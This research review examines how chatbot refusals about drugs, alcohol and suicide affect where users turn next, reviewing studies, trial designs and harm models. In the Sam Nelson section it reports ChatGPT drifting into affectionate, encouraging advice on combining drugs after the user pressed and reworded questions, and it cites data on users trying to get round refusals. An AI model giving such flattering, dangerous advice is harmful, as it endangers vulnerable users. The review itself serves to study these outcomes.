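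Not everyone wanted to remove social pressure. One professional suggested that an AI could follow up a referral by asking whom the user had called, and encourage them to call someone if they hadn't. She reasoned that people who feel close to an AI wouldn't want to disappoint it. That might get some people to call, but others might lie about having called or stop replying.

Nobody has tested these proposals against one another. They show what some users and professionals think would help, and people aren't always good at predicting what will change their own behaviour.

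### Would people come back?

It is well established that people prefer answers to refusals, and that they usually prefer refusals that give a reason or suggest an alternative over those that do neither. The evidence that refusals make people feel judged comes mainly from a few interviews. None of these studies compared the same refusal with and without a reproach, so they don't cleanly measure the effect of tone, even on feelings.

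These studies provide even less evidence about what people do next. Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues were much less willing to use a chatbot again after a flat refusal than after partial compliance (2.51 against 4.28 out of 7). Nahar and colleagues found that people's ratings of an AI, which included whether they intended to use it again, did not drop overall when it occasionally refused. The results may differ because Zheng and colleagues asked immediately after each reply, while Nahar and colleagues asked after all 18 replies, most of which were answers.

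Neither experiment recorded whether anyone stopped using the chatbot, and people who say they would stop may keep using it. One user Tang and colleagues interviewed turned to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT, but one person's account can't show whether a differently worded refusal would have kept them on ChatGPT.

No controlled experiment described here tracked whether people sought help after a refusal, where they went or how good that help was. In September 2026, Nahar and colleagues still listed the effects of different refusals on later behaviour as a subject for future research.

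## Where do people go after a refusal, and are those places worse?

Most users who keep writing after a refusal repeat their request to the same assistant. Where users go when they leave is largely unknown, because chat logs don't record what they do next. The likely alternatives include both better and worse sources of help than the assistant that refused, and a friendly tone is a poor guide to a source's quality.

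| Destination | How often people choose it after a refusal | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| The same assistant, asked again | The usual choice of people who keep writing | Depends on whether it gives in, and on what it then says |
| Another well-known assistant | Unknown, though switching takes seconds | Often right on basic facts, weaker on amounts and mixtures |
| A model with looser rules | Unknown, though votes suggest some demand | Lower quality overall, but not clearly worse on basic drug facts |
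| A search engine | Unknown, but many people use one already | Anything from expert advice to nonsense |
| A forum | Unknown | Practical experience, with gaps and delays |
| A friend or relative | Unknown, and many people fear being a burden | May know little, but can notice an emergency |
| A professional | Unknown, and a referral may not make it likelier | Usually the best informed, for those who can reach one |
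| Nobody | Unknown | No new misinformation, but no help either |

### Asking the same assistant again

Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse one user's request and answer a nearly identical one from another user. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to estimate how refusals affect whether users send another message, based on public logs of conversations with 15 models.

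In 7 of the 13 comparisons with enough data, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The biggest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Kireyev's figures imply that about 34 in 100 refused users would have written again if GPT-4 had answered, but only about 17 did.

About 83 in 100 people fell silent after the refusal, but 66 of them would have done so anyway, many presumably because they wanted only one answer. Counting all 83 as driven away would overstate the effect almost fivefold.

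The drop was smaller for later versions of GPT-4, at 13 points for the November 2023 release and 10 for the January 2024 release. For GPT-4.1 mini, the newest model in the study, it was close to zero. Users may have got used to refusals, or the refusals may have improved. The mix of users may also have changed, which could affect the results because the drop for GPT-4o was 8 points in one group of users and 3 in another.

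Kireyev also had a language model sort the next messages of users who did write again.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, reworded or refined the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Tried to get round the rules or pressed harder | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Changed the subject | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complained | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4.3% | 1.9% |

Nearly 8 in 10 still wanted the same thing. Rewording could be the most dangerous option for the person with the pills, because the new question may leave out the alcohol. But it can also be harmless, as when someone explains what they meant and the assistant corrects its misreading.

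The study compares refusals of every kind with answers, so it measures the effect of being denied an answer. Kireyev split one GPT-4 model's refusals by length as a partial check on wording. Short refusals produced a 17-point drop and long ones a 10-point drop, though the margins of error overlap. Length is also a poor measure of tone, as with Pasch's votes.

These users were probably not typical. The two sites that collected the logs attract enthusiasts and people testing the models, and Kireyev kept only requests that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. The logs also can't show whether someone gave up on a chatbot for good. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45 percent of long-term departures followed a single failed exchange, but that chatbot had made no progress on the customer's request, rather than refusing it.

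### Trying another assistant

A user refused by one assistant has a fair chance of getting an answer from another, because models differ widely in how often they refuse. One of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after refusals.

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modelled how refusals might affect competition between AI companies. They used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how users weigh the quality of a reply against the risk of a refusal. They then calculated how the market would divide if people chose models on that basis.

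Proprietary models, such as OpenAI's, generally gave better replies than open models, which anyone can download and run, and they held larger market shares. But they also refused more often, so open models could still compete for risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that proprietary models could take more of the market if every model had to follow the same moderation policy.

This supports part of the chain from refusal to harm, since it suggests that strict rules push some demand towards lower-quality models. But the voters weren't switching assistants. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) explains that the site picks two models at random and hides their names until the user has voted. A vote shows which reply someone liked, and a person who likes a rival's reply may still go back to the assistant they know.

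It's uncertain how much that habit matters, so Caoui had to run the calculations twice, once assuming people chose the best model for every question and once assuming they stuck with one company for everything. If most people stick with one company, a single refusal will seldom send them elsewhere.

Caoui also found that users strongly dislike replies with a negative or tentative tone. A scolding refusal is negative, but a polite refusal or an honest warning can be too. The analysis wasn't designed to separate them, so it doesn't show whether the scolding itself has an effect.

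### How good chatbots are on drugs and alcohol

"Lower quality" in a vote means that people liked the reply less, not that its facts were wrong. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested factual accuracy with 2,160 questions that people who use drugs might ask. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is safe to drive after taking a particular drug. Another 372 asked for a number, such as how soon a drug takes effect, and 150 asked about mixing two drugs.

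They took the correct answers from four harm reduction sources and tested 11 models. Four came from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini). The other seven were open models, including Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3, Gemma 3, Phi-3.5 and two built for medicine, HuatuoGPT and OpenBio. Each model answered once without reference material and once with passages from the four sources. The table gives results for five of the models.

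| Model | Yes/no questions right, from memory | Yes/no questions right, with sources | Gave a usable reply to number questions, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.0% | 93.0% | 99.7% |
| o3-mini | 87.7% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | 88.0% | 95.3% | 84.9% |
| HuatuoGPT (open, medical) | 88.2% | 94.7% | 99.2% |
| OpenBio (open, medical) | 59.0% | 55.1% | 81.5% |

GPT-4.1 and two of the open models each got about one in eight yes/no questions wrong. On simple facts, a person who moved from GPT-4.1 to DeepSeek-R1 would have got answers that were about as accurate, but someone who chose OpenBio because it was a medical model would have done much worse. These results don't cover models modified to remove their safeguards.

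The passages raised most scores, but they came from the same sources as the correct answers, so they probably helped more than they would in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues also found that the models had serious trouble with quantities and with the risks of mixing drugs, and the question about pills and alcohol involves both.

The high response rates don't show how often these models refuse ordinary users, because Wang and colleagues told each model that its task was to answer harm reduction questions and specified the format of its reply. Even so, Gemma gave a usable reply to only a third of the numerical questions.

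All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, and today's leading models probably make fewer of these mistakes. *Artificial intelligence tools answer addiction questions accurately but lack medical nuance* (Petrova, 2026) reports one somewhat newer test, in which a team at Florida Atlantic University asked the fifth version of ChatGPT 14 common questions about addiction. Students and addiction specialists rated three answers excellent and the other eleven satisfactory, with some needing more explanation than others.

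But the answer about withdrawal didn't mention that stopping alcohol or benzodiazepines suddenly can kill a dependent person. The answer about where to seek treatment left out national helplines. Each answer could be accurate and still omit what a particular reader most needed to know.

The questions were also tidy, since ChatGPT had helped write them. In *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support*, Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues (2026) used messier ones, with 25 messages based on real Reddit posts. Posing as a fictional person with a drinking problem, they held conversations with seven public chatbots over seven days. Some were general assistants and others were built for behavioural health. Four clinicians then rated the transcripts.

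The chatbots scored highest for empathy, at 4.6 out of 5, and lowest for the quality of their information, at 2.7. None used stigmatizing or judgmental language, but all gave at least one piece of advice that the clinicians considered inappropriate, overstated or inaccurate. Overall averages for the seven chatbots ranged from 2.1 to 4.5, and the specialist products did no better than the general ones.

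That may be the section's most useful result for this question. A user who left a scolding assistant for any of these seven would have escaped the scolding, but might have got good or poor advice. They would have had trouble telling which, because the tone was kind either way.

An earlier study suggests the same. Clinicians often rated AI answers to questions from Reddit recovery forums as warm and high-quality, but some were dangerous. Brenda Curtis, one of the researchers, told Filter that the dangerous answers included wrong helpline numbers and support for detoxing at home when the person needed medical supervision. The study used GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now very old.

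### Sam Nelson

After ChatGPT refused to answer his question about kratom in November 2023, the California student Sam Nelson went back to ChatGPT. The original report, SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), draws on 18 months of chat logs that his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave to the reporters.

In his first message, Nelson wrote that he wanted to avoid an overdose and that there wasn't much information online. He seems to have tried other sources before he came to ChatGPT. Over the following months he returned repeatedly to talk about drugs, and also about homework, computer problems and his anxiety.

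ChatGPT later began giving Nelson specific advice on taking drugs and recovering from them, and it once wrote "Hell yes" before encouraging a stronger experience. It told him it loved him too. Nelson sometimes pushed for these answers by rewording questions or demanding that it stop dodging them.

Not all of the replies were reckless. Two weeks before Nelson's death, a friend used his account to report a possible overdose, and ChatGPT called it a life-threatening emergency and urged them to get help. But over the ten-hour conversation, the replies became more relaxed. When Nelson asked about blurred vision and said he didn't want to hear about the dangers, ChatGPT told him that what he felt was normal. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at UC San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer that question without discussing the dangers.

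In May 2025 Nelson told his mother about his problems, and she took him to a clinic. He died the next day, at 19, from a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom. Hours earlier he had asked ChatGPT whether Xanax would help with nausea from the kratom. According to SFGATE, it warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him not to add Xanax if he had been drinking, which he had, but it also said that a small amount could calm him.

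His parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. This is the lawsuit over a 19-year-old's death that the OECD described. According to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*, they claim that ChatGPT recommended the combination without warning of the risk. That is hard to reconcile with the warning in SFGATE's account, although a warning followed by advice on how to go ahead may barely count as one. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and told SFGATE that it designs its models to refuse or safely handle harmful requests and to encourage people to seek real-world support.

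The case shows that a warm source can be the worse one. ChatGPT's first reply was curt and unhelpful, but it referred Nelson to a health professional and told him nothing that could hurt him. The later replies were affectionate and detailed, and they made dangerous plans sound sensible. If a researcher had asked Nelson which version he preferred, or counted how often he came back, the dangerous version would have scored much higher.

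His trust in ChatGPT made things worse. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, he had used ChatGPT as his search engine since high school. When his mother asked whether it was always reliable, he told her it had access to "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right".

This one case can't show the effect of tone, because too much else changed between the first reply and the last. OpenAI had replaced the underlying model, the conversations had become very long, and earlier chats now shaped later answers. ChatGPT also became more willing to answer as it became warmer, and a cheerful assistant that still withheld the advice might have done him no harm. The first refusal didn't moralize, so we can't learn from it what effect a moralizing one would have had. We also can't know what he would have done if ChatGPT had kept refusing, or had answered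 his first question with a clear explanation of the risks.

### Search engines and forums

Many people who ask an AI about drugs have also searched Google, as had most of the young adults in Triguero Roura and Mauro's survey. *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model Chatbot Use* (Harding, Bovopoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites an Australian study in which Google was the most used source of information on alcohol and other drugs, followed by specialist websites and then doctors. That ranking describes where people go in general, and the order could be different after a refusal.

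The quality of what they find varies widely. A search can lead to a health service or a stranger's blog, and the reader has to tell them apart, which is harder for people who struggle with health information. But specialist sites can be better than a chatbot. In one of the five studies that Harding and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4's answers to 22 real questions compared poorly with material written by experts. In another, 59 of ChatGPT's 64 answers about alcohol problems were fully based on evidence. Only three of the five studies recommended using chatbots for this kind of information.

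Search results may also be less persuasive than a chatbot's answers. In PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, campaigner Imran Ahmed argues that a chatbot is more insidious than a search engine because it turns information into a plan for one person, and because people see it as a trusted companion. If he is right, some people would be safer reading the same facts on a web page, although a web page, unlike a chatbot, can't ask whether they have been drinking.

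Unlike the other two, forums have members who have taken the drug, but they also depend on volunteers. *AI applications in supporting online vulnerable communities* (Wang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the lead researcher on HRIPBench, describes how stigma and the threat of prosecution push people who use drugs out of formal care and towards online communities. Help there can save lives, but coverage is uneven, and someone who posts about slow breathing at four in the morning may die before anyone replies.

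Few firm figures exist on how accurate forum answers are or how long people wait for them. This is a serious gap, because forums are among the places people most worry users will turn to after a refusal. On a forum, other members can at least correct a bad answer, which doesn't happen in a private chat. Forums may also be less separate from chatbots than they look, since SFGATE noticed that some of ChatGPT's advice to Nelson used vocabulary common on Reddit.

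Moderators are trying to fill some of the gaps with software. Wang built a chatbot for these communities, and expert moderators thought it gave more effective support than Reddit's existing automated tools. According to Filter, a moderator of a large drug forum on Reddit pinned a link to Drugbot, the harm reduction chatbot, at the top of the page. So someone who leaves an AI for a forum might find a better chatbot there.

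### Friends, professionals and nobody

A refusal could do good if it sent people to someone who cares about them. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why that may not happen. The researchers surveyed 202 US adults who had recently had mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had thought about suicide in the past year.

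The most common reason for turning to an AI, given by 62 percent, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. The next was fear of being judged or misunderstood. About 40 percent had nobody they trusted to talk to, so many of those who feared being a burden did have someone and were protecting them. If an AI refuses to talk to people like these, they still have the same reason to avoid talking to a friend.

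Most already had some access to professionals, since 71 percent were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. But 21 percent were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One looked after a husband with Alzheimer's and had nobody to watch him if a hospital admitted her, a problem that rewording a refusal would not solve.

Three quarters of these users said the conversations were often or very often helpful or a relief, and 3 percent said they were often harmful. Yet 54 percent had seen an AI encourage or normalize harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to other people, or reinforce a belief with no basis in fact.

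The people at most risk were more likely to have seen one of the three behaviours, though they reported about the same benefits as everyone else. Two thirds of those with active suicidal thoughts had seen one, compared with 44 percent of those without. Among the 21 people who had been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, 90 percent had. Heavier use didn't explain the difference. People in crisis may raise more dangerous subjects, which gives an AI more chances to respond badly.

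So when an AI turns away someone who is suicidal, it may deprive them of real comfort or spare them a harmful reply. The survey can't show which is more common because it had no questions about refusals, and people who gave up on AI entirely after a refusal couldn't have taken part.

The study did ask about referrals, which most refusals use to direct people to another source of help. Nearly 9 in 10 participants had seen an AI suggest professional or crisis support. Those suggestions had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95 percent confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). When an AI had suggested a friend, relative or peer, people were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 1.34 to 3.49).

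This might mean that suggesting a friend works better than giving a phone number, or that an AI suggests friends to people who have mentioned having some. We would need a trial to find out which, but an assistant could easily suggest a friend and give a number too.

Developers also disagree about what a chatbot should do when a user declines outside help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested chatbots in 2,550 conversations about suicidal thoughts in which the user kept turning down outside help and then changed the subject. In about half of them, the chatbot recommended outside help again after the subject changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1 percent of its conversations and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 99 percent.

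The three most persistent chatbots rarely presented themselves as a source of support, so a user who had ruled out a helpline might feel they had nowhere left to turn. Claude models seldom repeated the referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. The test looked at what chatbots wrote, so it is still unclear which approach leads more people to get help or keeps more of them talking.

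People who don't ask anyone else after a refusal are the hardest to study, because giving up leaves no record. In a chat log, they look the same as people who call a doctor. Giving up may be the best result for someone idly curious about a drug, but it is probably the worst for someone who has already swallowed the pills.

### What happened when other sources closed

Two well-studied cases show how people can respond when a source they rely on is suddenly closed to them. Neither involves AI or a change in tone, so they are evidence only about the effects of losing access.

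In August 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription opioid, replaced the pills with a version that was harder to crush and so harder to misuse. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but many people switched to heroin. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), the economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the change and then roughly quadrupled. They estimated that a heroin death replaced each death the new pill prevented.

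Heroin deaths might have risen at that time anyway, for instance because heroin was getting cheaper. But they rose most in places where people had used more prescription opioids and had easier access to heroin beforehand, as one would expect if people were switching to heroin.

The second case is closer to a refusal, because it involves information and companionship rather than a drug. Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. In a 2016 paper, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied how these communities responded, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Members moved to altered versions of the banned tags. Participation and support were 15 to 30 percent higher in the communities around the new tags, and the posts there contained more about self-harm.

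The members who moved may have been the most committed, in which case the new communities would look worse even if the ban had changed nobody. The study also couldn't track people who gave up and left, and the restrictions may have worked for them.

Both cases make it plausible that refusing a request can send some people somewhere worse. How far they apply to chatbots depends on how badly the person needs what they asked for. Someone dependent on opioids becomes ill without them, and people in the Instagram communities were losing contact with one another. Someone whose chatbot won't tell them a dose may just drop the question. But they may already have the pills, in which case the refusal leaves them with the drug and no advice on how much to take.

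## How could the downstream effect be measured?

To measure the downstream effect, researchers would have to find out where users go after each wording of the refusal and how often people come to harm in each place. A randomized trial of ordinary size could measure where they go. Serious harm is rarer, so a trial that counted it directly might need more than 170,000 refused users.

Most current tests of chatbots measure what the chatbot writes, not the downstream effect on users, who can ignore even a perfect referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, for example, counted how many times out of ten a chatbot still recommended outside help after the user had turned it down. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to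 resources. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which followed a workshop with AI companies and clinicians, listed "evaluating outcomes that actually matter" among the problems still to solve.

### Adding up the harm

Suppose we know what share of refused users go to each destination after a given wording, and what share of the people who go there come to harm. Write $s_{w,d}$ for the share who go to destination $d$ after wording $w$, and $h_d$ for the harm rate there. The expected harm under that wording is

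$$H_w = \sum_d s_{w,d} \times h_d$$

The table works this out for 1,000 refused users. Every number in it is invented.

| Destination | Harmed per 1,000 who go there | Go there after neutral wording | Go there after moralizing wording | Harmed, neutral | Harmed, moralizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts a service | 2 | 150 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Accepts the assistant's safety information | 3 | 350 | 250 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
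| Search engine | 5 | 200 | 220 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Forum | 8 | 150 | 210 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| Unrestricted model | 15 | 50 | 80 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Gives up | 10 | 100 | 140 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.30 | 6.33 |

In this example, the moralizing wording harms about one more person per 1,000, an increase of 19 percent. Most of the increase comes from people who go to forums or unrestricted models, or who give up.

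Now suppose that all six destinations harm 5 people in every 1,000. Both totals become 5.00 and the gap disappears, although the moralizing wording still sends people to different places. So researchers need to know both whether scolded users go elsewhere and how much more dangerous those places are.

The gap is sensitive to guesses about the harm rates, especially the rate for people who give up, the group researchers know least about. If most of them were only curious, their harm rate might be 1 per 1,000 instead of 10, and the gap would shrink from 1.03 to 0.67.

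The formula assumes that a destination is equally dangerous whichever wording sent someone there. That could be wrong, because someone who has just been scolded might leave the alcohol out of a forum post and get worse advice as a result. Each destination would then need a separate harm rate for each wording. A real study should also add a destination for people who reword the question and ask the same assistant again, since most people who keep writing seem to do that.

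Raw harm rates could mislead too. A crisis line might have a high rate of harm among its callers because people already in danger call it. Researchers need to estimate how often harm would occur among people who sought help elsewhere because of the wording, and they can't infer that from a destination's overall harm rate.

### Four study designs

Each of the designs below covers part of the chain from wording to harm, and each can mislead in its own way.

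| Design | What it can test | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette experiment | Whether people feel judged, and what they say they would do | People are imagining the situation |
| Live randomized test | Whether real users leave, return or accept a referral, and where they go if they answer a survey | Many users don't answer, and a new wording may also change the content |
| Donated chat histories with follow-up surveys | What people told the assistant, where they went next and how it turned out | Few people donate, and nobody assigned the wording at random |
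| Log analysis | Whether people reword the request, argue or fall silent | Harsher wording follows more alarming requests |

In a vignette experiment, participants read a situation and a reply, then say how they would react. Researchers could vary both the tone and the content of the reply to separate their effects. For the question about the pills, that would give four replies.

| | No reproach | With a reproach |
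|---|---|---|
| Withholds everything | "I can't give you an amount." | "I can't give you an amount. It's reckless and wrong to ask." |
| Withholds only the dose | "I can't give you an amount. Alcohol and these pills together can stop your breathing. If you've taken any, call Poison Help." | The same warning and referral, plus "It's reckless and wrong to ask." |

Comparing the two replies within each row shows the effect of tone, and comparing the two within each column shows the effect of the added help. The design can also show whether useful information makes a reproach easier to accept.

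A weakness of asking participants where they would turn after a refusal is that they aren't really drunk, frightened or ashamed. Researchers could recruit people who do mix pills and alcohol, and could end the experiment with real links to a helpline, a forum and a search engine. They could then record what participants choose instead of what they predict they would choose.

They would also need to use replies like the ones people get. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compared chatbots' ordinary apps with the programming interfaces that researchers often use. When chatbots directly answered high-risk questions about suicide, 73.9 percent of the answers in the apps included a referral, versus 64.4 percent through the interfaces.

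In a live randomized test, a company would give some users a softer default wording for refusals and leave the others with the current one. It should assign users before they ask anything, then compare the two groups from each user's first refusal onwards. The company would also have to check that both versions refuse the same requests and offer the same help.

Instructing a model to be less judgmental doesn't always work, so comparing it with the current version understates the effect of tone. Suppose the current version moralizes in 60 percent of its refusals and the softened version in 10 percent. The rates differ by only 50 percentage points, so a true tone effect of 5 percentage points would appear as 2.5.

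Donated chat histories could link a conversation with what happened afterwards. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people, who also completed a depression questionnaire. In conversations about health, ChatGPT recommended a professional about as often to people with at least moderate depression symptoms as to everyone else (16.9 percent versus 16.0 percent).

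Sehgal and colleagues couldn't tell whether people used ChatGPT instead of human help or alongside it. A study of refusals could find out by asking donors, soon after each refusal, whom they had turned to next. It would have to include less frequent users, because the 2026 study's minimum of about once a week would exclude anyone who had quit ChatGPT after a moralizing refusal.

People who share their chats may also differ from other users. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a site for chatting with invented characters, and only 237 shared their chat histories. Someone who hides drug use from a doctor has a reason to hide it from researchers too.

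Logs are the cheapest source of data and the easiest to misread. Imagine that an assistant moralizes in 80 percent of its refusals of alarming requests and 20 percent of its refusals of mild ones. Suppose too that 30 percent of people with alarming requests never return, compared with 10 percent of people with mild ones, and that tone makes no difference to either group. With 1,000 refusals of each kind, the share who never return would be

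$$\frac{800 \times 0.30 + 200 \times 0.10}{1000} = 26\%$$

after moralizing refusals, and

$$\frac{200 \times 0.30 + 800 \times 0.10}{1000} = 14\%$$

after neutral ones. The log would show a gap of 12 points even though the moralizing had no effect.

Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing people who sent nearly identical requests and happened to get differently worded refusals. Kireyev similarly used the randomness in models' replies to compare refusals with answers. This approach works only if the requests are alike, including anything the user said earlier in the conversation.

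The absence of later searches in a log is harder to interpret. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, studied suicide-related searches, mostly on Bing. Among people who clicked on a helpline notice, 38.6 percent later made another such search, compared with 40.1 percent of those who didn't click, a difference that could easily be chance. They also report that people who had searched for "kill myself" were less likely to look up suicide methods in the following week. Cheng and Yom-Tov suggest that these people may have been satisfied with what they found, or may have harmed themselves.

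### Live experiments on crisis referrals

Researchers have run live experiments on how to word an offer of help, though none of those below tested reproach. One of the most useful took place in 2017 on Koko, an app where people post about their problems and other users help them see the situation differently. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) randomly assigned 39,450 people to one of two versions of the app as they signed up. Software, with help from human moderators, then flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis.

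Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services. People in the control group then went on using the app, while those in the treatment group had to say how likely they were to use the services. 21.8 percent said "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not contacting them, and could tap one to read a short, sympathetic response. For example, 42.5 percent didn't want anyone to call the police, and they could read that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

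Several hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Of those who replied, 48.9 percent of the treatment group said yes, compared with 39.8 percent of the control group. But only 41.3 percent of the flagged users replied. If we assume that none of the others used a service, the figures fall to 20.5 and 16.1 percent, a difference of about one person in 23.

This result gives some support to the idea that a few sentences can change what people do in a crisis. However, the treatment added information as well as sympathy, and being asked about their plans may have prompted some people to act, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of tone. The result also relies on people's own reports of what they did. One of the three researchers, Morris, co-founded Koko and therefore had a stake in the outcome.

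A similar approach did not improve the main outcome in a Dutch trial. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,222 visitors to a helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little intention of getting in touch. They read either the site's usual advice or a message tailored to their reason for holding back, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. Among those who finished, 33.1 percent clicked through to the helpline after the tailored message and 35.7 percent after the usual advice.

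The two trials conflict less than they seem to. The Dutch researchers recorded immediate clicks, whereas Koko asked users about the next several hours. The Dutch researchers also asked both groups why they were holding back, while Koko asked only its treatment group. If that question accounted for much of the effect in the Koko trial, it could have helped both Dutch groups equally.

A study of search advertisements came closer to changing only the wording. Onie, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement*, ran Google advertisements in Australia for a support website. One version opened with phrases such as "Looking for some support?" and the other with ones such as "Help for suicidal thoughts". The rest of the text was closely matched.

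| What the person had searched for | Clicked when the ad didn't mention suicide | Clicked when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, such as "feeling so alone" | 5.11% | 2.77% |
| Suicidal thoughts, such as "I want to die" | 3.50% | 4.93% |
| Help, such as "suicide help" | 6.33% | 8.85% |

Naming suicide made people who hadn't mentioned it less likely to click. It seems to have made those who had mentioned it more likely to click, though that increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Across all searches, the click rate fell from 5.15 to 3.15 percent, because most searches didn't mention suicide. A company that looked only at the average would have dropped the wording that seemed to suit the people at most risk.

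A trial of moralizing refusals should therefore plan a separate analysis of users who already feel ashamed. The advertising study is weaker than the other two, however, because one version ran in March 2022 and the other in August, and something other than the wording may have changed in between.

### How many people a trial would need

Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80 percent power at a 5 percent significance level. This means that the trial would detect a real difference of the expected size four times out of five, and would wrongly report a difference one time in 20 if there were none. To compare two percentages, $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

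$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

In the invented example, 15 percent of users contacted a service after a neutral refusal and 10 percent after a moralizing one. A trial would need about 680 people in each group to detect that difference. That would also be enough to detect the shift towards forums, from 15 to 21 percent.

Detecting the difference between harm rates of 5.30 and 6.33 per 1,000 people would take about 85,000 people in each group. Even in a trial that large, researchers would expect only about 450 harmed people in one group and 540 in the other. The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference, so very small differences require very large trials.

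These numbers include only people whose outcomes the researchers know. If only 41.3 percent replied, as on Koko, the trial would need to start with about 1,650 people in each group to study referrals and more than 200,000 to study harm. The people who reply could also differ from those who don't. On Koko, high-risk users seemed slightly less likely to reply, and people who come to serious harm after a refusal may not reply at all.

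Slow recruitment can end even modest trials. Harvard University's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)* was a trial of a Koko-style intervention on a social network for US servicemembers and veterans. It stopped early because it enrolled people too slowly to reach its target.

The largest AI companies could probably recruit enough users for a trial that measures harm, if they were willing to run one. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, though only some of them meet a refusal.

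Outside researchers could do this more cheaply by measuring where people go in a trial with one or two thousand people in each group, estimating the harm rates from other studies, and combining the two with the formula above. The result would be no more reliable than those harm rates, so the researchers should report a range of totals under different assumptions.

### When the tone labels are wrong

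Researchers who study logs and donated chats have to label which refusals moralized. Li and colleagues used a language model for this, and its labels sometimes differed from those of human coders. Labelling mistakes usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

Two figures describe the mistakes. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of refusals labelled "moralizing" that really are. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share labelled "neutral" that really are. When some refusals have the wrong label, each group contains a few members of the other, and the two groups look more alike:

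$$\text{observed difference} = \text{true difference} \times (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)$$

Suppose that 15 percent of people use a referral after a neutral refusal and 10 percent do after a moralizing one, and that the labels have a PPV of 0.85 and an NPV of 0.90. The group labelled "moralizing" is then 85 percent moralizing and 15 percent neutral, so 10.75 percent of it use the referral ($0.85 \times 10 + 0.15 \times 15$). In the group labelled "neutral", 14.5 percent use it ($0.90 \times 15 + 0.10 \times 10$). The measured difference is therefore 3.75 percentage points, compared with a true difference of 5.

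Detecting the smaller difference takes about 1,230 people in each group instead of 680. *Misclassification Bias Illustration*, a teaching handout, gives a more drastic example where a 20 percent error rate reduces a 60-point difference to 36 points.

A labeller that looks accurate can still perform badly if moralizing is rare. Consider a labeller that correctly identifies 90 percent of moralizing refusals and 90 percent of neutral ones. If half of all refusals are moralizing, its PPV and NPV are both 0.90, and the measured difference is 80 percent of the true difference. If only one refusal in ten is moralizing, half of the refusals labelled "moralizing" are really neutral, and the measured difference is less than half of the true one. CTSpedia's *Example of Misclassification Bias* makes the same point about medical studies.

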